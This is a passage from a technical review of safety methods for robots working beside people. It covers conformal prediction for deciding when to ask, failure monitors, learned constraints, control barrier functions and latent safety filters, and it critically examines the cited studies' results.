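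Their model uses the position of the partner's hand to predict where the gripper should be, and gives a variance for that prediction. Near the demonstrations, the variance reflects how much the demonstrators differed. Far from the demonstrations, it rises to a fixed high value. The controller balances a penalty for being off target against a penalty for using force, and divides the first penalty by the variance. For movement along a single line, this makes the stiffness inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a hundredfold increase in variance cuts the stiffness to a tenth.

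Silvério and colleagues used seven demonstrations to teach a robot to accept a paint roller, and five to teach it to paint strokes on a board that its partner held. Each skill had its own model, and the model with lower uncertainty had more influence on the arm. When the partner's hand was outside the regions covered by the demonstrations, both models had high uncertainty, and the partner could move the arm freely.

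This is a good default for a paint roller because the robot needs neither an alarm nor an answer from anyone. It is less suitable for an open cup, which a light push can spill. The model also bases familiarity only on the hand's position. If the colleague's hand is in its usual place but their head is in the way, the arm stays stiff. Silvério and colleagues suggest adding posture and gaze to the inputs, mainly so that the robot can tell more tasks apart, but this would also help here.

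### A calibrated list of answers

A robot that is unsure what a person wants sometimes needs to ask, because yielding to a push does not help in that case. Suppose a colleague says "put the coffee next to me", and there is room on both sides of the laptop. The robot should ask which side, but if it asks about every instruction, people may not want to use it. Yuan and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

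The robot draws ten possible action sequences from its policy. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images from actions, generates images of each sequence's result. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words, such as "the robot puts the cup to the left of the laptop". The program merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". Another language model then estimates the probability that each option is what the person asked for.

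Language models are often overconfident, so these probabilities need calibration. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 tasks with known right answers, half of them with ambiguous instructions. In each task, the robot has to choose at two or three stages. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the language model gave to any right option at any stage. A high score means that the model gave at least one right option a low probability.

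The target was 85%. The program sorts the 80 scores and takes the 69th, because 0.85 × 81 = 68.85, which rounds up to 69. If that score is 0.9, the robot from then on keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. If a new task comes from the same source as the 80, its score is equally likely to rank in any of 81 places, so the chance that it lands in the first 69 is 69/81, or about 85%. Whenever it does, every right option stays on the list at every stage.

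What the robot does next depends on the list:

- If only one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person which one they meant and then checks again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct it, and later trains on the correction.

In the coffee example, the robot might assign a probability of 0.55 to "left of the laptop", 0.35 to "right of the laptop", and a total of 0.1 to two other options. Left and right both pass the threshold, so the robot asks.

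Calibration alone can make the list reliable but too long to be useful. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the language model list what the person might mean before it evaluates the options. One of their instructions was to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten sampled actions use the right-hand hole, a model that evaluates them directly tends to accept them, since most people are right-handed. If it first lists the possibility that the person is left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above". Prompting the model to reason step by step did not have the same effect and often led the robot to ask about nearly every task.

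### What the questions achieved

The table shows results for a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. Without steering, the policy succeeded in 35% of trials.

| | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions | Wrong actions in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated choice of action | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 3 |
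| Calibrated, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% | 6 |

Calibration and questions reduced the robot's wrong actions from ten to three. Training on the corrections then raised the success rate, but wrong actions rose again to six because the robot no longer asked anyone to take over in any of the 40 trials. That increase is small enough to be chance. Still, stopping to ask for help and doing the wrong thing both count as failures in a success rate, although they are very different for someone sitting within the robot's reach.

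People also had to do less with the new method. On the cup task, they controlled the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. On the block task, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. These figures somewhat understate the effort the new method requires, because Yuan and colleagues count each question as a single step of human effort, however long the person takes to read and answer it.

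The approach builds on KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which applied conformal prediction to plans written by a language model. With KnowNo, too, the robot acts when one option remains and asks when there are several. However, KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it picks. If the colleague wants the cup on a narrow ledge and the arm can't place it there, the robot may correctly settle on one interpretation of the request and still drop the cup. Yuan and colleagues' options describe what the policy would do, so the robot can detect when none of them is good enough. Their calibration also aims to keep every acceptable option on the list, while KnowNo's aims to keep at least one. Keeping them all leads to more questions but makes the robot less likely to guess between two things the person might have meant.

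### What 85% means

The guarantee is an average over tasks like those in the calibration set. Suppose the colleague sits still in nine tasks out of ten and reaches across the table in the tenth. A list that contains the right answers in 94% of the tasks where the colleague sits still and 4% of the tasks where they reach will contain them in 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 4% = 85% of tasks overall. The guarantee would hold even though the robot would fail almost every time the colleague reached. A designer can avoid this by calibrating the two kinds of task separately, if they know in advance which differences matter.

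A higher target needs more data. With 80 tasks, a 99% target would require the 81st score, which doesn't exist. Reaching 99% takes at least 99 tasks, and reaching 99.9% takes at least 999. At those minimums, a single badly judged task sets the threshold and can make the list very long. Training changes what the policy does, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of corrections. A new partner who gives different instructions would be another reason to recalibrate.

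The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions leave nothing out. In simulation and in the block task, where small contacts decide the outcome, success fell slightly short of the target because the world model was not precise enough. A description can be correct and still omit the danger. For example, "the robot puts the cup to the left of the laptop" can be true of a movement that passes under the colleague's chin.

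The robot also checks its options only two or three times per task and carries out the chosen actions in between. If the colleague leans forward after a check, nothing in this method makes the robot reconsider.

### Predicting failure before and during a movement

Other systems check for possible failures more often. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a mobile robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, then works out its own version by trial and error. Before each movement, it samples candidate movements close to what the person did. A separate network for each type of failure estimates how likely each candidate is to cause it. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest risk. If none is safe enough, it reverses its last movement and tries another way, and if that keeps failing, it goes back and changes its grip.

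Bahety and colleagues trained these networks in simulation, so the real robot did not have to learn from accidents. Across seven tasks, 0.6% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the networks. But trial and error takes many actions. If failures were independent, a 0.6% rate would still mean a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action in every hundred.

The types of failure come from a fixed list: collisions of the arm or the base, joint limits, excessive force, a lost grip and a dropped object. The list accounts for a human colleague only as something the robot might hit. Reversing the arm's motion can't undo a spill, and it is safe only if the space the arm has just left is still empty. A person working at the same table may have reached into that space.

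*ReAP* (2026) also checks each action chunk before the robot carries it out and monitors the camera images during the movement. The advance check adds about 14 milliseconds to each prediction. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, was 0.80. The alarms did not stop the robot in this test, so the test did not measure how many failures the system would prevent.

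*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) lets the alarms trigger a recovery. Its monitor uses only the instruction and the camera images, so it works with any policy. In 40 trials in which two real arms packed reels into a box, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of them, and no false alarm set off a recovery. Each judgement took about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough to detect a dropped reel but slow for a hand in the arm's path, because a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 cm in that time.

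Monitors that detect a robot's failures need examples of failure, and careful operators provide few. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that read a policy's internal signals. On one group of simulated tasks, they separated failed from successful attempts perfectly. On a real robot, they scored 0.84 (uncertainty range 0.64 to 1), where 0.5 is guessing. The simulated robot carried on after it had failed, so about two thirds of each failed recording showed the failure. The real robot's operator rightly stopped it early, which left about two seconds of failure for the monitor to learn from.

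An alarm also doesn't fix the problem that triggered it. In *RoboMATCH* (2026), monitoring reliably interrupted the robot when something went wrong, but recovery still depended on whether the robot could track the object, grasp it again and find a new plan in time. In one run, an alert about a slipping block stayed unresolved until the trial was nearly over.

### Getting the partner to show what they want

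Sometimes a robot can find out what its partner wants without asking. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer the work towards "critical decision points", where the partner's next action will reveal a lot about their goal. For each situation, the robot's program predicts what a person would do next under every possible goal and adds up the differences between these predictions. A high total means that the next action will distinguish between the goals.

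In one cooking example, the partner may be making a salad or a stew, which share most of their ingredients. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan, so the partner has to use one or the other. If a stew-maker would use the pan nine times out of ten and a salad-maker one time out of ten, seeing the partner use the pan raises the probability of "stew" from 50% to 90%.

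Ghose and colleagues tested their method on 30 simulated recipes that took 18.7 steps on average. The human and robot together needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7 to 11 for three other methods. The evidence from real people is limited to two recipes on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the partner. The method also assumes that the partner takes turns with the robot, makes no mistakes, doesn't change their mind and is pursuing a goal on the robot's list.

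One could object that this manipulates the partner, because the robot chooses its actions partly for their effect on someone who doesn't know it is doing so. In the kitchen, the robot does the neutral tasks itself, which leaves the partner with the tasks that reveal their plan. A partner who hadn't decided between salad and stew then has to decide sooner, and may decide differently. Ghose and colleagues also use the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot startles its opponent into moving and then moves out of sight to watch where they go. The robot uses the same calculation in both cases, and that calculation doesn't account for whether the partner would mind.

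The objection is weak when the robot does something useful that it had to do anyway, such as fetching the onions, and the partner can still do as they like. It is much stronger when the robot creates a situation just to see the response, for example by moving hot coffee towards the colleague to see whether they reach for it or pull back. A designer could rule this out by allowing only actions that help with the task under every likely goal, and by telling partners that the robot works this way. Asking a question is more open than either kind of action, and it lets the partner answer that they want neither salad nor stew. But Ghose and colleagues have a point that a long series of questions is also a burden, and that people can't always stop to talk.

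### Time and patience

Handing control back to a person takes time. In Oh and Matsubara's experiment, the person had to press one button to align the robot with a ring in their hand and hold down another to move it. Suppose a monitor needs 0.2 seconds to raise an alarm and the worker needs another second to react and take control. If the arm moves at 25 cm a second towards a hand that approaches at 50 cm a second, the gap closes by 90 cm in that time. On most tables, they would collide before the worker could take control. The robot therefore has to slow down or stop by itself and ask afterwards. Questions work best for decisions that can wait, such as where to put the cup down.

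The robot also needs to ask the right person. The colleague can tell the robot where they want the coffee but may not know how to steer the arm to correct its movement. The worker can correct the movement but may not be there.

Finally, people get tired of being asked. Oh and Matsubara treat the number of handovers as a measure of stress, and Yuan and colleagues count the steps that people control, but neither study measured whether the answers got worse over a working day, as they probably would. A colleague who has confirmed the same place for the cup forty times will probably confirm it the next time without looking, even if the laptop is now there.

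## Learning safety limits from people

A colleague who is tired of questions may approve a movement that brings hot coffee close to their own face, so the robot should refuse some movements regardless of what anyone answers or how much time they would save. "Never bring the cup within 20 cm of a face" is such a limit, while "keep a comfortable distance" is a preference that the robot can weigh against speed.

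A large penalty is a poor substitute for a limit because the robot can still accept the penalty to finish faster, as it does when it hedges over several reward functions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated robot to lift a green block from between two red ones, with a penalty for knocking over a red one. After they tuned the reward weights, the robot still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs. It had learned to lift the green block even when a red one would fall.

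With a safety limit, the robot maximises its reward only over paths on which a constraint function c satisfies c(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step. Several limits combine without weights because the robot avoids everything that any of them forbids. A limit learned while the robot carries coffee can also apply when it carries a screwdriver. However, a robot that wrongly believes a route is forbidden never takes it, so it never finds out that the route is allowed.

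An engineer can specify how far a robot must stay from a person's face, but perhaps only the people in the workshop know that nobody should carry liquids over a certain stack of drawings. It would help if the robot could learn such limits from them.

### What an untaken route suggests

If the worker keeps taking a long way round, something may forbid the short way. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They start from a known reward R, such as a cost for distance, and assume that people choose better paths more often. With a set C of forbidden squares or actions, the probability of a path ξ is

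P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a path that nobody demonstrated makes Z(C) smaller, which makes every demonstrated path more probable. The best new limit is therefore the one that rules out the paths the robot most expected to see, without ruling out any that it did see.

Suppose a table is divided into a three-by-three grid of squares, and the cup has to get from the middle square on the left to the middle square on the right. For simplicity, there are only three routes: through the centre, which takes two steps, and round by the back or the front, which takes four. Each step has a penalty of 1. The worker goes round by the back five times.

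| Forbidden | Probability of one trip by the back | Likelihood of all five trips, compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 1 |
| Front | 12% | 1.8 times |
| Centre | 50% | 2,300 times |
| Centre and front | 100% | 73,000 times |

The worker passed up a much shorter route five times, so a limit on the centre explains the trips far better than no limit. But the limit in the last row fits even better. This always happens when the robot can consider any possible limit, because the most likely one forbids everything the worker didn't do.

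Scobee and Sastry therefore add limits one at a time, starting with the one that rules out the largest share of expected paths, and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold. With the threshold they used, their method would still forbid the front in this example, though a single trip by the front would remove that limit. Their measure of fit depends only on the proportions of different trips, so five identical trips count as much as fifty.

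They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The program first learned how strongly people preferred short paths from their walks through the empty space. It then detected the obstacle from the detours, but also wrongly marked three empty squares as obstacles.

This method can learn a limit only if every demonstration obeys it. One careless trip through the centre rules out a limit there, however many careful trips the worker has made. In the noisily rational model of rewards, the same lapse would only have shifted the probabilities.

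### Routes that nobody noticed

The calculation assumes that the worker knew about the shorter route and could have taken it. The worker may not have noticed it, may be following a habit, or may find the arm awkward to move there. The robot then learns a limit that nobody intended, which usually only makes the task take longer.

The opposite error, missing a real limit, is more dangerous. Nobody carrying a cup across a table passes it over a colleague's head, because that would be a detour. The route would be missing from the demonstrations even if it were allowed, so the robot can't infer a limit from its absence. For the same reason, Scobee and Sastry's program failed to discover a forbidden diagonal move in a simulated grid, since nobody heading for the goal would have used it. If the cup later has to go on a shelf behind the colleague, the route over their head may become the shortest,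 and the robot will not have learned to avoid it.

Newer methods still depend on the demonstrator's good judgement. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a program that learns limits from safe demonstrations alone. It first learns from the recordings how the system responds to commands. It then changes the demonstrated commands slightly and predicts what would have happened. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the demonstration, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Training also checks that the demonstrations are close to optimal under the learned limit.

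If the demonstrator took the best permitted path, any path that earns more reward must break a limit. But if the demonstrator merely overlooked a better path, a robot using this reasoning would wrongly conclude that the better path is forbidden.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas CF-KKT learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.43, although it also had recordings that could include violations. In five simulated walking and running tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. A simulated four-legged robot using CF-KKT still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps beyond the limit, compared with 82 using ICSDICE.

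A robot can also ask for demonstrations that would reveal a limit. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) had the program use its current estimate of the limit to choose where the next demonstration starts and ends. This found limits more accurately than choosing those points at random, in both simulation and hardware experiments. In the coffee scene, the robot could ask the worker to carry a cup to the shelf behind the colleague, giving the worker a reason to show that the short route is unacceptable.

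Tests with human demonstrators are still rare. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that there is no public set of human demonstrations for Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks. It compares methods on 40 human demonstrations per task.

### When it is already too late to stop

A demonstrator who never hits anything never enters a state where a collision is unavoidable, so a learner can't tell from the recordings which states are collisions and which inevitably lead to one. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, including the failure states themselves. The size of this set depends on how fast the demonstrator's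 system can turn and brake. They confirmed this using two simulated cars and about 200 demonstrated trips, where the more sluggish car produced a larger forbidden area around the same obstacle.

This matters whenever a person and a robot move differently. Suppose a worker carries the cup by hand at 50 cm a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the worker needs 2.5 cm to stop. A robot that has to brake at 1 metre per second squared to avoid spilling needs 12.5 cm. If it learns the limit from the worker's movements and brakes only when it reaches that limit, it overshoots by 10 cm.

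Qadri and colleagues show that a limit learned from an agile system carries over to a less agile robot if the robot accounts for its own braking distance when planning. A limit learned from a less agile system makes an agile robot needlessly cautious. They suggest learning from several systems with different dynamics and treating only the area that all of them avoid as off-limits.

### Control barrier functions

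A control barrier function makes the robot slow down before it reaches the limit. It gives every state s a number h(s) and has to meet three conditions:

1. In safe states, h(s) ≥ 0.
2. In dangerous states, h(s) < 0.
3. Wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the robot's next action must satisfy [h(next state) − h(s)] / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

Here Δt is the length of a time step, and α is an increasing function of h with α(0) = 0. The third condition, the rate condition, limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin.

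For the coffee robot, h could be the distance from the colleague's face minus 20 cm, with α(h) = 2h per second. At 40 cm from the face, the margin h is 20 cm, so the robot may approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 25 cm it may approach at up to 10 cm per second, and at 20 cm it may not move any closer. With ten decisions per second, each step uses at most a fifth of the remaining margin, so the margin never drops below zero. A robot that checked only the first two conditions could reach the limit at full speed.

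A filter applies the rate condition to any policy, including one that knows nothing about safety. It carries out the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet the condition:

a* = the action a that minimises ‖a − π(o)‖, subject to condition 3.

If the cup is 25 cm from the colleague's face and the policy outputs a speed of 30 cm/s towards the face and 10 cm/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the face to 10 cm/s and hardly changes the sideways speed. When the cup is far from the colleague, the filter changes neither speed.

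The filter can only work if a suitable action exists. If the colleague leans towards the cup at 50 cm a second from 25 cm away, the robot would have to back away at 40 cm a second to meet the condition, and the arm may not manage that without spilling. Contact during a handover causes another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of contact-rich tasks that the equations of motion change abruptly when contact begins or ends, so a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at that moment.

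### Showing the robot what is too close

Engineers usually write barrier functions by hand. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method that learns one from ordinary users. Users shouldn't have to demonstrate a burn or a cut, so they show "near-dangerous" states instead. These must surround the dangerous states, so that a robot that never enters a near-dangerous state can't reach a dangerous one.

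A neural network then learns h from two sets of examples. Every state in the task demonstrations counts as safe, and the user supplies the near-dangerous states. Training minimises

sum over safe states of max(−h(s), 0) + sum over near-dangerous states of max(h(s), 0),

which penalises negative values for safe states and positive values for near-dangerous ones. This covers the first two conditions. The third is left to a shield that filters the robot's actions.

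The shield samples a batch of actions from the policy and checks each one against the rate condition. If more than a tenth pass, it averages those that passed, because the average usually reflects the policy's intended action. The shield also checks the average, since averaging a safe step to the left and a safe step to the right may produce a step straight into the colleague. If the average fails, the robot takes the safe action closest to it. If a tenth or fewer of the sampled actions pass, the shield tests random actions to find unsafe directions, widens the policy's spread along those directions, and samples again.

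Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to produce behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. SECURE also used an AIRL policy, but added the shield to it.

| Task | Completed, AIRL | Completed, SECURE | Dangerous episodes, AIRL | Dangerous episodes, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
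| Pushing a top-heavy block (simulated) | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Cutting tofu near a person's arm (real robot) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These large improvements didn't make the robot worse at its task. But SECURE had examples of near-dangerous states and AIRL didn't, so the comparison mainly shows that such examples are valuable. In the driving task, a simple hand-written distance limit might have done as well, because Yang and colleagues used such a rule to generate the near-dangerous states. In the cutting task, no contact in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true contact rate of about one in four.

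### Twelve people and their own limits

In SECURE's user study, 12 people first guided a robot arm through placing a cup of coffee. The researchers then replayed the movement and paused it at four points. At each pause, participants moved their own arm around the robot to show which distances felt safe or unsafe, and tilted the cup to show the same for angles. Each person's session took less than an hour.

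In a second session, participants reached for books while the robot placed the coffee. Yang and colleagues trained the policy and the barrier function either on the participant's own data or on everyone's. The table shows how safe people felt, on a scale up to 42.

| | Barrier from own data | Barrier from pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from own data | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Policy from pooled data | 36.4 | 35.8 |

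None of the differences was statistically significant, and people felt safer with the pooled barrier under one policy but with their own barrier under the other. The study also had no version without a shield, so the ratings can't show how much the shield contributed to people's sense of safety.

The participants' comments suggest that people do differ in what they find comfortable. With the pooled barrier, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found the robot "overly safe" because it avoided their arm even from far away. A third said that their own barrier matched "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Twelve people may be too few to detect such differences in average ratings.

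In this study, the person who set the limits also sat beside the robot. In the coffee scene, the colleague, rather than the worker, should therefore show what is too close. Even then, people may accept a shorter distance when they move their arm towards a still robot than when the robot moves towards them.

### Testing SECURE's assumptions

Yang et al. acknowledge that their method assumes every state in a task demonstration is safe. If the worker brushes past the colleague's elbow during one demonstration, the network learns that this distance is safe, even if the colleague has shown that it isn't. Dealing with faulty demonstrations requires other methods.

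The shield also has to predict where each action would lead. In the real tasks, the program could calculate where the arm would go but could not predict where the person would move next. Its description of the scene included positions but not speeds, so it could not distinguish a hand rushing towards the knife from one at rest. The arm also received only five commands a second, which is slow when a person's hand is in its path.

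The learned barrier worked well when the training data were good. In a simple simulation with a known barrier function, a network trained on 1,600 correctly labelled states misjudged 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. The barrier performed worse when near-dangerous examples were scarce, as they probably would be in practice. In the driving task, with one near-dangerous example for every four safe ones, the network labelled everything as safe, and the collision rate rose to 73.7%, about the same as without a shield.

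One of the paper's claims is hard to accept as it stands. Yang and colleagues report that SECURE performs well even when half the labels are wrong. But if someone flips half the labels at random, a "safe" label is equally likely on a safe state and on a dangerous one, so the labels contain no information about safety. The loss function leads to the same conclusion. For any given state, the expected loss is

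½ max(−h, 0) + ½ max(h, 0) = ½ |h|,

which is smallest when h = 0. The ideal network would therefore output zero everywhere, and could not distinguish a face from an empty table.

The detailed results for the block task suggest what may have happened.

| Labels flipped | Block reached the target | Block fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 17.0% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 3.0% |

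The block fell less often with 25% or 50% wrong labels than with 10%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the network was learning what is dangerous. A more likely explanation is that an arbitrary barrier blocked many useful pushes, so the robot barely pushed the block and it didn't fall over. Success also varied greatly between training runs.

This doesn't explain the driving task, where collisions stayed at 5.3% with half the labels flipped. Perhaps the procedure left more information in the labels than the description suggests, or the shield's averaging prevents some collisions by itself. Yang and colleagues could have checked by reporting how accurately the barriers trained on flipped labels classified states, as they did for barriers trained on few examples. In either case, the result doesn't show that careless labelling is harmless.

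The loss has a related flaw even when the labels are correct, because setting h = 0 everywhere gives a loss of zero. Training did not reach this solution in the simple simulation, but the formula does not rule it out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use a similar loss with a margin, which pushes h above a positive value for safe states and below the negative of that value for unsafe ones.

### Filters that work from camera images

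Some failures are easy to see but hard to describe in a formula. Nobody can easily write down when a cup will spill, but anyone can look at a picture and say whether it has. The filter from Nakamura and colleagues learns from such pictures. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z changes with each action. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative for them. The program then computes

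V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

V is negative if a failure is already visible or if every possible action leads to one. The robot practises avoiding failures inside the world model, so this stage causes no further real spills. In the task with the red and green blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but they did not visibly fall until step 28. The filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot knocked over a red block from 36% to 20%.

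On a real robot arm, the task was to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. To create an unsafe policy, the researchers demonstrated lifting the bag by the wrong end, with the opening secretly sealed. Every demonstration looked successful, but the policy spilled sweets as soon as the bag was open. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. Demonstrating the coffee task with an empty cup could likewise produce an unsafe policy.

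This filter doesn't intervene until failure is close, then takes over completely, which often stops the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the sudden switch with a rate condition. To make this possible, their method, LatentCBF, penalises jumps in the classifier's output during training, since an output that jumps from "safe" to "failed" gives no warning in between. It also trains the safety estimate on the task policy's own actions, not just cautious ones, because the estimate will later be used to evaluate the policy's actions. The table shows 60 trials with the bag for each method.

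| | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Sudden switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Both filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF let the robot finish more often. LatentCBF can compare 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds. The researchers chose the three starting positions so that the policy would nearly always fail from one, always succeed from another and have mixed results from the third, so the percentages depend on that mix. They also state that the method has no formal guarantee, because it learns both the world model and the safety estimate from data.

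An image-based filter can respond only to information its world model keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same latent state z, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, a full cup and an empty one may look identical from the side, so the filter must either treat every cup as full or risk spilling some. Designers can add safety labels while training the world model, or train a separate image encoder on them, but labels can't recover information the camera didn't capture.

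With *AnySafe* (2025), the partner could set the limit by giving the robot a picture of a situation to avoid. The filter then adapts without new training. In a test on a physical robot, an arm swept small objects across a table while avoiding the arrangement in the picture. A colleague could in principle photograph the cup too close to the laptop, although the test involved only the positions of objects, not anyone's comfort.

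### Limits for large pretrained models

Developers can also build safety into the training of a vision-language-action model (VLA). Constrained training gives each unsafe moment a cost and looks for the policy that maximises

average reward, subject to average total cost ≤ d.

The program multiplies the cost by a weight, which it raises while the average cost is above d and lowers when the average is below d. The designer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be, but the result is weaker than a limit on every step. If a spill has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the policy may spill one cup in a hundred, and nothing checks individual actions after training.

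The method also needs examples of things going wrong, which VLA developers rarely have. Zhang and colleagues add that large pretrained models still misjudge which force, region or tolerance a safety instruction refers to. Following "do not exceed 5 N on the cable", for example, requires finding the cable, then measuring and limiting the force on it. Their survey describes systems in which the large model turns the instruction into an explicit limit and a separate filter enforces it. This seems better near people, because an engineer can read and correct the limit before the robot moves. According to the survey, such systems handle unfamiliar situations better, but still have trouble when contact begins or ends and when shapes or materials vary.

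A filter also interferes with action chunks. If it changes the third of 16 planned actions, the remaining 13 no longer fit the arm's position. The filter should check every action against a fresh image, and the policy should predict again after any large change. Even then, the filter may push the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. This happened with LatentCBF from the third starting position, where 60% of trials ended in a stall. A stall does little harm if the robot is holding the cup level and its arm isn't blocking the colleague's way out.

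## Using faulty demonstrations and guarding against planted ones

A safety filter has less to correct if the policy never learned the dangerous movement. What the policy learns depends on the recorded demonstrations, and some of them will be faulty. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by hand-guiding, joystick and gesture. Although they had received safety advice, about 4% of their 168 demonstrations could have damaged the robot or the task board if replayed.

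The cause of a bad demonstration determines what the robot can still learn from it.

| Cause | In the coffee scene | What the robot can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | The worker wants to keep clear of the colleague but jerks the arm towards them | The intended route, if the jerks differ from trip to trip |
| Careless | The worker forgets about the colleague and goes direct | How to hold and place the cup |
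| Failed | The cup tips over halfway | Which situations lead to a spill |
| Deliberately negative | The worker shows how close is too close, and says so | What to avoid |
| Malicious | Somebody records a swing at the colleague's face and files it as an ordinary trip | Nothing useful |

The near-dangerous states that people show on purpose in SECURE are negative demonstrations in this sense.

### Why cloning repeats every fault

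Behaviour cloning ignores why a demonstration is faulty. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded trips pass the colleague at 30 cm and 10 pass at 5 cm, and the camera images beforehand look the same in both cases. A policy trained with the logarithmic loss fits these recordings best when it gives the close pass a probability of 10%, so a robot making 40 trips a day passes at 5 cm about four times. A policy trained on squared error instead learns the average, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 cm, so every trip is slightly worse than a 30 cm pass. Recording another thousand trips by the same people would not change either result.

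Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, observe that a cloned policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator's average. It may do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. Mistakes from clumsiness sometimes are, but a habit of cutting the corner near someone's elbow is not.

### Giving bad demonstrations less weight

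The simplest remedy changes how much each demonstration counts. Training then minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ × (copying error on demonstration i),

where a weight of 0 removes a demonstration altogether. If the ten careless trips get a weight of 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1, the probability of a close pass falls from 10% to 1/91, or about 1.1%.

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for setting the weights, which start from a small set of trusted demonstrations and train a classifier to tell them from the rest. If the classifier gives a recorded movement a probability c of coming from the trusted set, then c/(1 − c) estimates how many times as common the movement is in that set as in the rest. A movement with c = 0.8 gets a ratio of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets 0.25.

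Hoang and colleagues tested such methods on 18 simulated datasets, scoring random behaviour as 0 and a reference expert as 100. Cloning the large mixed collection averaged 26.4. Cloning only the trusted demonstrations averaged 2.9, because there were far too few. ILID, which uses a classifier to pick out expert-like behaviour, reached 32.4.

A classifier like this measures how closely a trip resembles the trusted set, which is only a proxy for quality. If the colleague is on the right in every trusted trip, a careful trip around a colleague on the left looks unusual and may receive less weight.

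### Doing better than the demonstrator

Reweighting still leaves the robot copying somebody. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed how a program could surpass all its demonstrations if someone ranked them. In their method, T-REX, a neural network learns a reward function R by minimising

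−Σ log P(better path preferred),

where the sum covers the ranked pairs and P is the same ranking probability as in Bayesian REX, with β = 1. The program then practises by trial and error to earn as much of this reward as it can. T-REX settles on one reward function, whereas the later Bayesian REX keeps a probability for each of many.

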